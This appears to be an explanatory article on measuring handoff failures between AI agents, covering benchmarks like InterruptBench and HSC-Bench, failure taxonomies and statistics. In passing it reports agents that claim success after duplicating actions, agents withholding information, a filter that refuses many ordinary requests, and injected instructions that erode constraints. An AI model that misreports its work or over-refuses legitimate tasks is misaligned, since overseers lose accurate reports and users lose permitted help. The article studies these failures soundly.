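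The problem grows when the person has done the first part of a task across several programs. OpenAI's Computer History, an optional feature for Mac computers, turns a user's activity into a timeline that ChatGPT can consult. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes its predecessor, which built memories from screenshots. 9to5Mac reports that the new version logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. According to OpenAI's release notes for business customers (2026), it does not record microphone input or system audio.

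With this feature on, an agent could learn that the employee had opened the supplier's price list before changing the order, but not what the supplier told him on the phone. Typed text can be as private as a screenshot, so OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* recommends pausing the feature for sensitive work. The timeline will therefore have gaps during that work.

### When the user changes the goal

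A user can also interrupt by changing the request, without touching the browser. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of change. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction removes an unnecessary condition.

The InterruptBench benchmark uses 165 web tasks on five kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered first request and a later message that restores the original one, and the researchers checked both. They ran each agent on the altered request and counted its actions. Then they replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

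The table shows the share of tasks solved with the message and, in brackets, the share solved without it. The last column comes from a version with three messages of mixed kinds.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) | 39% |
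| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) | 14% |

The first three columns follow from the paper's counts of solved and failed tasks. (Two captions in its appendix reverse the labels, as a comparison with the main results shows.)

All the models used the messages. Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is still difficult even for strong models, but their comparison can't quite establish this. The agents without the message lacked information they needed, so they were bound to do badly. Opus failed 45% of tasks after an addition, but no agent received the complete request at the start, so it is unclear how many of those tasks Opus would have failed even without the interruption.

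Every version of a task ends with the same complete request, but four of the six models solved fewer tasks when they had to assemble it from three changes (last column) than from any single change. Sonnet and Haiku did about equally well either way. Some of the drop may come from having fewer actions left after the final message, but frequent changes of mind also seem to hurt performance.

### Undoing the steps that depended on the old goal

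In one of the map tasks, the agent accepts a change and still gets the answer wrong. The user asks how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and requests the route. Then the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, another place in the city.

In the failed run, the agent registers the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so it reports the difference between two times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it replaces the starting point and has the map recalculate the routes before answering.

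The conversation contained the new goal, but the workspace still reflected the old one, much as the fund-managing agents kept the shares they had bought for an earlier goal. To find what to undo, an agent can check which of its completed steps used the fact that changed. Here the starting point affects the route and both travel times but not the destination, which can stay.

Redoing a step on a map takes a few seconds, but an order is harder to correct. If an employee changes the delivery address after an agent has ordered lamps, editing the form has no effect because the supplier already has the old address. The agent has to contact the supplier, and it should tell the employee this instead of reporting that it has updated the address.

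### Continuing work that contains a mistake

In these experiments, the user announces the change. A harder case is a mistake the person hasn't noticed making. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They gave models the beginning of a short program containing a planted error, such as a wrong operator, and asked for the rest. With a single error, the pass rate of CodeGen-2B, a small model, fell by more than half.

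That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models had to continue the text after the error, whereas a current agent can go back, change the faulty line and run the tests. Agents can also repair human mistakes that somebody has pointed out, such as the bugs reported in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench gives the agent a bug report, which tells it that something is wrong. A programmer who hands over a half-written invoice function usually believes that the finished half is correct. Neither SWE-bench nor the studies by Guo and colleagues and Zou and colleagues test whether an agent would notice that the finished half rounds each line before adding them up and so loses a few cents. Models often continue from another model's errors, but assuming the same rate for human errors would be a guess, because those may look different and carry more authority.

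A useful test would give agents the same unfinished work with and without a planted mistake, never mention the mistake, and count how often they notice it, repair it and tell the person. The work should also include choices that look odd but are deliberate, like the order for 24 lamps. Otherwise, an agent that "corrects" everything unusual would score well, even though it would also wrongly change the order back to 20.

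## Measuring handoff failures in AI agents

A test of handoffs needs a list of failures to look for, because many of them don't show up in the share of tasks solved. Suppose a shop's agent passes a customer's case to another model, and her lamp arrives at the right address. The case counts as solved even if the second model refunded her twice and spent an hour gathering information the first had already found.

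### Six kinds of failure

Most of the handoff problems described so far belong to one of six types:

| Failure | Example from the shop | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lost constraint | The receiver orders the replacement without the manager's approval | A forbidden action in the log, or a blocker missing from the record |
| Repeated action | The customer gets a second refund | Two side effects with the same purpose |
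| Rediscovery | The receiver asks the carrier again whether it can change the address | Steps that yield only what the sender already knew |
| Trust in a false claim | The record says the refund has arrived, and the receiver tells the customer so | A claim the receiver acts on without checking it |
| Stale state | The receiver relies on Friday's approval of a $60 lamp that now costs $75 | An action based on a price or version that has since changed |
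| No owner | The agent has stopped, and no colleague knows the case is theirs | The time between the sender's last action and the receiver's first |

One failure can cause another. If the record wrongly lists a refund as unsent, the receiver may send it again. The repeated refund appears in the log, but the false claim caused it. It helps to note both failures, because an idempotency key on the refund would prevent the duplicate but leave the false claim for the next receiver.

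KC and Budathoki found three handoff problems when they read through their agents' runs. Some notes left out a test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some receivers trusted the sender's interpretation and continued along an unproductive path. When the sender passed on everything, receivers spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence.

The best-known list of failures in teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from 150 trajectories with the help of six expert annotators. The annotators' independent labels reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. A language model that applied the finished list reached 0.77 against the human labels. The published shares cover 1,642 trajectories:

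| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
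| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they describe the mix of failures and not how often a run fails.

MAST's categories fit handoff failures only loosely. "Repeating steps" covers both issuing a second refund, which costs $60, and rereading a file, which costs almost nothing. A lost constraint could be classed as disobeying the task, losing the history or withholding information. Trusting a false claim mostly falls under checking. Stale state and a missing owner have no clear counterpart, perhaps because agents in a team usually work within a single session, which leaves little time for prices to change or for a case to be forgotten.

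The shares are also a poor guide to how often handoffs fail in a particular system. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies in which constraints disappeared without any attacker. In one, on financial rules, the rate at which policy facts weakened rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when a lead agent passed work to subagents.

### Finding the failures in the logs

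*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models used as judges disagreed about the causes. Counting repeated steps can also mislead. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to newer models, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition is exploration, so a handoff test should count repeated side effects separately from repeated reading.

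A team can draw up a first list of failures from a fairly small sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category but only 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. Poor information sharing and misread tool results, which both matter for handoffs, were among the rarest labels. It is better to search every log for such failures with a program than to rely on a sample.

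### Branching from one checkpoint

To isolate the effect of a handoff record, researchers can stop one sender, save a checkpoint and start several receivers from identical copies of it, changing only the record, as KC and Budathoki did. Comparing two complete runs can't isolate this effect, because the two senders may have left different files.

If an agent acts on outside services, each copy has to include simulated versions of those services. Otherwise, a refund issued by one receiver will appear in another receiver's list. All receivers also need the same instructions, tools and remaining budget.

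Experimenters should choose the checkpoint by a fixed rule, such as "after the first failed test", that uses only what the log contains at that moment. Picking promising moments by hand will make handoffs look better than they are.

It is also a mistake to leave out tasks on which the sender never gets that far. Suppose two senders each attempt 100 tasks, and a receiver takes over whenever a sender has produced a working draft:

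| | Sender A | Sender B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that reach a working draft | 80 | 40, mostly easy ones |
| Tasks the receiver then completes | 60 | 34 |
| Success among tasks handed over | 75% | 85% |
| Success among all tasks | 60% | 34% |

Sender B looks better if the experimenter counts only the handoffs, although the pair with sender A completes almost twice as many tasks.

In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained by imitation and one trained further by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Either version could start or finish a household task in a text game. The starting version handed over the task when the game was exactly two correct actions from success. Both versions then continued from copies of the same state, with matching random seeds.

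The version with the extra training reached such states about six times as often. Across all tasks, switching to it as the finisher also helped more when it had started the task. When Liu and Qian counted only the tasks that reached the handoff, the estimated difference was in the opposite direction, but the margin of error was wide.

### What to compare, and what to vary

The record under test needs four references:

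| Reference | What the next worker gets | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing passed | The files and the original request | Whether the record helps at all |
| Everything passed | The files and the full history | What the shorter record loses or gains |
| No handoff | The sender continues with its own history | What changing workers costs |
| Fresh start | The original files and the original request | Whether the unfinished work was worth keeping |

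Handoff experiments often don't test having the receiving model start the task over, though for one pair of Claude models this gave better results and was cheaper than continuing with the full history. Performance with the full history isn't an upper limit, since strong models sometimes do better without a weak model's history.

The timing, direction and number of handoffs can each affect the result, so a test should vary them one at a time. In the nine-model comparison by Khraishi and colleagues, 16 of the 72 switches between different models significantly changed performance on answering questions about a text, and 18 did so on following instructions. Chance alone would produce about 4 on each task. Some switches that hurt performance in one direction made no difference or helped in the other, so a test should cover both directions.

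Tests of handoff chains can pass the same total work through one, two, four or eight handoffs. Li and colleagues suggest comparing each record of completed work with the actions agents took. This would show where a false claim first appears, whether later models act on it and whether any of them corrects it.

With 60 tasks, three checkpoints per task and three repeats, a full design needs 2,340 runs for one pair of models. Testing the record and three of the references at each checkpoint takes 2,160 runs, and a fresh start for each task adds 180. A team that can't do that many runs should cut checkpoints before tasks, because results from the same task tend to be similar.

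### Four separate scores

A run can do well in one respect and badly in another, so a test should report at least four scores:

- Outcome. Is the task complete and correct? Runs in which the sender had already finished the work need their own figure, since the receiver only has to leave it alone.
- Effort. How many steps, how much money and how much time did the receiver need? The cost of writing the record belongs here too, although KC and Budathoki leave it out of their main figures.
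- Earlier commitments. Did the receiver keep to the constraints, decisions and promises that it inherited?
- Harmful side effects. Did it pay twice, delete something or send a message that it should not have sent?

Chen and colleagues report both the share of runs that end in a decision that breaks a requirement and the share that end in a decision that meets all of them, because an agent can avoid harmful side effects by refusing every request. They also tested filtering records before agents passed them on. The filter blocked every harmful decision that resulted from the injected instructions in their test, but with the model Qwen3-8B it also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests, which the first rate alone would not have shown.

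Evaluators should score the handoff record separately from the final action, because *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* found that the action can be correct even when the record is damaged. A program can check the record for each constraint in turn, much as Yibo Liu graded notes fact by fact. Evaluators should use the simulated service's own log to measure side effects, since agents often report success after creating a duplicate.

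### HSC-Bench

In October 2026, Li and colleagues used several of these ideas in HSC-Bench, the Handoff State Continuity Benchmark. It contains 1,039 tasks, including the simulated order service task in which the sender changes an address.

In 300 of the tasks, the receiver takes over a real coding problem after the sender has taken ten actions, and has to name the relevant lines of code. The score is F1, which combines the share of named lines that are relevant with the share of relevant lines that the receiver named. In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, including 41 of the 55 relevant ones, so its F1 was 2 × 41 / (44 + 55), or 0.83.

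The other 739 tasks are synthetic. The receiver has to continue a conversation, an order or a report on unfinished programming. Each task *i* has *K*ᵢ yes-or-no criteria: 17 for a conversation, 10 for an order and 8 for a report. The task's score is the share it meets:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*K*ᵢ) Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the receiver meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A receiver that correctly reports an order but repeats the address change might meet nine of ten criteria and score 0.9. Li and colleagues therefore also report full passes, the share of tasks in which the receiver meets every criterion.

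For each task, GPT-4.1 wrote a structured state, a short record of facts, commitments, earlier actions and remaining work. The comparison text was the most recent part of the conversation, cut to the same number of tokens, so any difference in results comes from the text's content and organisation, not its length.

| Receiver | Full passes, recent transcript | Full passes, structured state | Full passes, full history | Mean score, recent transcript | Mean score, structured state |
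|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 89.7 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% | 86.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% | 78.0 | 85.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 82.8 | 79.5 |

All six receiving models achieved more full passes with structured state than with the recent transcript. Structured state also helped all six find relevant code, mainly when the relevant file had dropped out of the recent transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at finding code but not at continuing work, so neither ability is a reliable measure of the other.

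The full history raised GPT-5.4's pass rate to only 57.9%. When Li and colleagues gave it the correct current state, it reached 85.3%. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in working out what is true now from a complete history, and a longer record can't solve that. GPT-5, the sender, had a pass rate of 53.0% when it continued from its own full history, so switching models did no visible harm here.

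With structured state, Kimi K2 fully passed 67 more tasks, but its mean score fell by 3.3 points. It improved by 6.1 points on conversations and got worse by 9.4 on orders. Full passes can rise while the mean falls because a task that goes from meeting 16 of 17 criteria to meeting all 17 adds a full pass but gains only 6 points, while a task with no usable final report can lose most of its score. Someone who wants flawless handoffs from Kimi would choose structured state, but someone who wants to avoid very bad ones might not.

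Receivers reported completed actions more accurately, but they repeated the address change in about as many tasks. Averaged over the six receivers, the share of order tasks with a correct report of completed actions rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, while the share with at most one address change stayed at about 95%. Li and colleagues also checked 19 tasks where both kinds of record clearly stated that the change was complete. Receivers repeated it in 2 of 114 runs with the structured state and in none with the transcript. Both repeats came from the same task, so they show that a clear record doesn't always prevent a repeat, but not that structured records cause repeats.

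### How far to trust HSC-Bench

The results depend heavily on the list of criteria. When Li and colleagues added a criterion about matching the order's status in a particular field of the report, five of the six receivers passed fewer tasks with structured state than with the recent transcript. Claude went from 9.1 points better with structured state to 9.9 points worse. Most of these reversals could be due to chance, but they make the original gains less certain. Only GPT-5.4 kept a clear gain, of 6.1 points.

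The 739 tasks come from just 17 families of similar scenarios. GPT-5.4 generated the tasks and helped select them, which may favour it as a receiver. The selection removed tasks that a model could answer too well from the recent transcript. This makes sense in a test of handoffs, but the gain from a structured record is probably smaller in ordinary work, where the last few messages are often enough. In the programming tasks, receivers only write a report and never edit a file or run a test, so the benchmark can't show whether they would continue the work correctly.

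### Telling a gain from luck

An agent can get different results when it repeats a task in the same set-up. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve set-ups, 60,000 attempts in all. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs' scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose the same text every time, didn't remove the differences. In one set-up, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times.

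In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs all passed 15 of 32 test scenarios, all failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16. If half of a team's handoff tasks vary like this, trying each record only once will produce many differences that the record didn't cause.

KC and Budathoki's data show how to test whether a gain is more than luck. Across their 181 interruptions, the full history raised Qwen's success rate by 6.1 points compared with the files alone. The pairs of runs break down like this:

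| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Solved only with the full history | 17 |
| Solved only without it | 6 |
| Same result both times | 158 |

The 158 pairs with matching results can't show which condition is better. If the history made no difference, each of the other 23 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6, in either direction, is

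*p* = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + … + C(23,6)] / 2²³ = 2 × 145,499 / 8,388,608 = 0.035

where C(23,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 23. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A value of 0.035 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gain is probably real.

With the structured note, Qwen solved 15 cases that it had failed from the files alone, and failed 7 that it had solved. The gain is 4.4 points, and the same calculation gives *p* = 0.134, meaning that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about once in seven or eight tries. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 9.4, so the note may do nothing or may help more than the full history appeared to. These results don't show that the history works and the note doesn't, because their gains differ by only three cases. A proper comparison would pair the history and note results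 case by case.

Even the p-value of 0.035 needs some caution, because KC and Budathoki made nine comparisons (three kinds of record with three receivers) and did not correct for this. If no record had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by nine, to 0.0056. All three of Devstral's gains meet that threshold, but none of Qwen's or Gemma's do.

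The 181 points also come from only 75 tasks, so they aren't independent. If the history helps on one task, it may help at all three of that task's checkpoints. Resampling whole tasks when calculating the interval accounts for this. In HSC-Bench, for example, GPT-5.4's mean score was 5.4 points higher with structured state than with a prose summary. The interval widened from 4.4 to 6.4 when Li and colleagues resampled single tasks, to 2.5 to 9.2 when they resampled whole families of tasks.

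A team can estimate in advance how many pairs it needs. Let *D* be the share of pairs with different results and *d* the expected gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 0.05 level, the number of pairs is about

*n* = (1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²))² / *d*²

With Qwen's figures for the full history, *D* is 0.127 and *d* is 0.061, which gives about 270 pairs. The figures for the structured note give nearly 490. Both numbers assume independent pairs, so using several checkpoints per task would raise them. Repeating each run reduces the noise from chance variation within a task, but it can't replace having more tasks.

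### When the benchmark itself has faults

The tests that decide whether a task counts as solved can also be wrong. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before dropping the benchmark in February 2026. It chose the problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set). Most of the faults were tests that demand a particular implementation or check for something not mentioned in the bug report. OpenAI did not audit the other problems.

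Faulty tests distort comparisons of records on the same task less than they distort rankings of models, because every receiver faces the same test. Tasks that nobody can pass mainly shrink the differences between records. If 16% of the tasks were impossible, a true gain of 7.3 points would appear as 6.1. But models often fail the faulty tasks, and KC and Budathoki left out the easiest tasks, so the share of faulty tasks in their experiment could be higher. These tasks may partly explain why so few receivers completed unfinished work.

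The other fault, contamination, could distort the comparison. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. This can make a note look more useful than it is, as well as making records look less useful. In one task, GPT-5.2 remembered a parameter named "edit_only" that the hidden tests require but the bug report doesn't specify. If a sender wrote that name in its note, the receiver would pass because the sender had memorized it, but the pass would count as evidence that the note was useful.

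Changing to another public benchmark may not help. OpenAI first recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, but its later paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks have serious faults and withdraws the recommendation. Results from SWE-bench Verified are still useful evidence about the direction of an effect, particularly when results from different models and other kinds of task agree, but the exact success rates are much less trustworthy. A new experiment should use private or recent tasks, have people check the tests against several correct solutions, and report results both with and without doubtful tasks.

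### When the receiver is a person

A model can restart from the same checkpoint with each of four kinds of record, but a person who has read the full history can't forget it before the next trial. One solution is to give each analyst four different unfinished reports, each with a different kind of record, and rotate the pairings across analysts so that every report appears equally often with each kind. The order should vary too, because people get faster with practice.

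For the report on returned lamps, three kinds of measurement would be useful:

- Time. The clock should run until the first correct action and again until the report is finished. The time to the first action of any kind has the same weakness as a driver's takeover time, which can be short when the takeover is bad. Both the median and the slowest tenth belong in the results.
- Quality. Reviewers who don't know which record the analyst had should judge the report. The experimenter can also plant a known mistake, such as the 1,200 deleted rows, and count how many analysts find it.
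- Awareness. Before the analyst starts, and again partway through, the experimenter hides the screen and asks what the manager wants to decide, which steps ran, why December is missing and which figures nobody has checked.

The questions should allow "I don't know" as an answer, because an analyst who realizes she doesn't know why December is missing will look it up. Confident wrong answers are more dangerous and should be counted separately. The questions may also draw attention to gaps in the record, so some analysts should do the work without them to show whether the questions change the result.

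### Handoffs in daily use

A company that already runs agents can learn a lot from its own logs if they cover the whole case. AI Evals FAQ's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025) recommends logging until the user's need is met or the session ends, rather than stopping when the agent hands over. The log should include the reason for the handoff, what information was passed on, how long the user waited, what the person who took over did and whether they had enough context.

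Some failures appear only later, so the shop should also watch each case for a few weeks. A customer who writes again about the same lamp reopens the case. A program can look for two refunds on one order, but a person has to decide whether the second was deliberate. The shop can easily calculate how long nobody held the case if the log contains the sender's last action and the receiver's first.

Agents mostly hand over difficult cases, so a higher rate of reopened cases after handoffs doesn't show that the handoffs caused it. The shop can test a new record by using it for a randomly chosen half of the cases that agents hand over. It should also track how often agents hand cases over. AI Evals FAQ points out that the best improvement is sometimes fewer handoffs, but the rate also falls if an agent keeps cases that it can't solve.

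A small sample of handoffs can miss rare failures. If the shop sees no duplicate refunds in 100 handoffs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Receivers in HSC-Bench repeated a completed address change in 18 of 2,316 order tasks with structured state, or 0.8%. At that rate, the shop would need to examine about 385 handoffs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Before a model change, Khraishi and colleagues recommend a "handoff regression", in which the new model continues old conversations that another model began. For an agent with access to payments, this test has to run in a simulation. After the change, they advise logging which model wrote each turn and watching the first turns after every switch most closely.

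### The least that a report should contain

Anyone who publishes or buys a handoff test should expect at least these figures:

- The models and their versions, the number of separate tasks, checkpoints and repeats, and the rule that chose the checkpoints.
- The share of tasks completed with the record, with nothing passed, with everything passed, without a handoff and after a fresh start. Tasks on which the sender never reached the checkpoint count too.
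- The number of pairs that each record gained and lost against "nothing passed", with an interval that resamples whole tasks.
- The median and the 90th percentile of the receiver's steps or working time, and the total cost per task, including the cost of writing the record.
- The share of records that kept every constraint, and separately the share of runs that obeyed every constraint.
- The number of duplicated, forbidden and otherwise harmful side effects per 1,000 handoffs, next to the share of legitimate tasks that the receiver refused.
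- For a system in use, the share of cases handed over, the median and 90th percentile of the time without an owner, and the share of cases reopened within 30 days.
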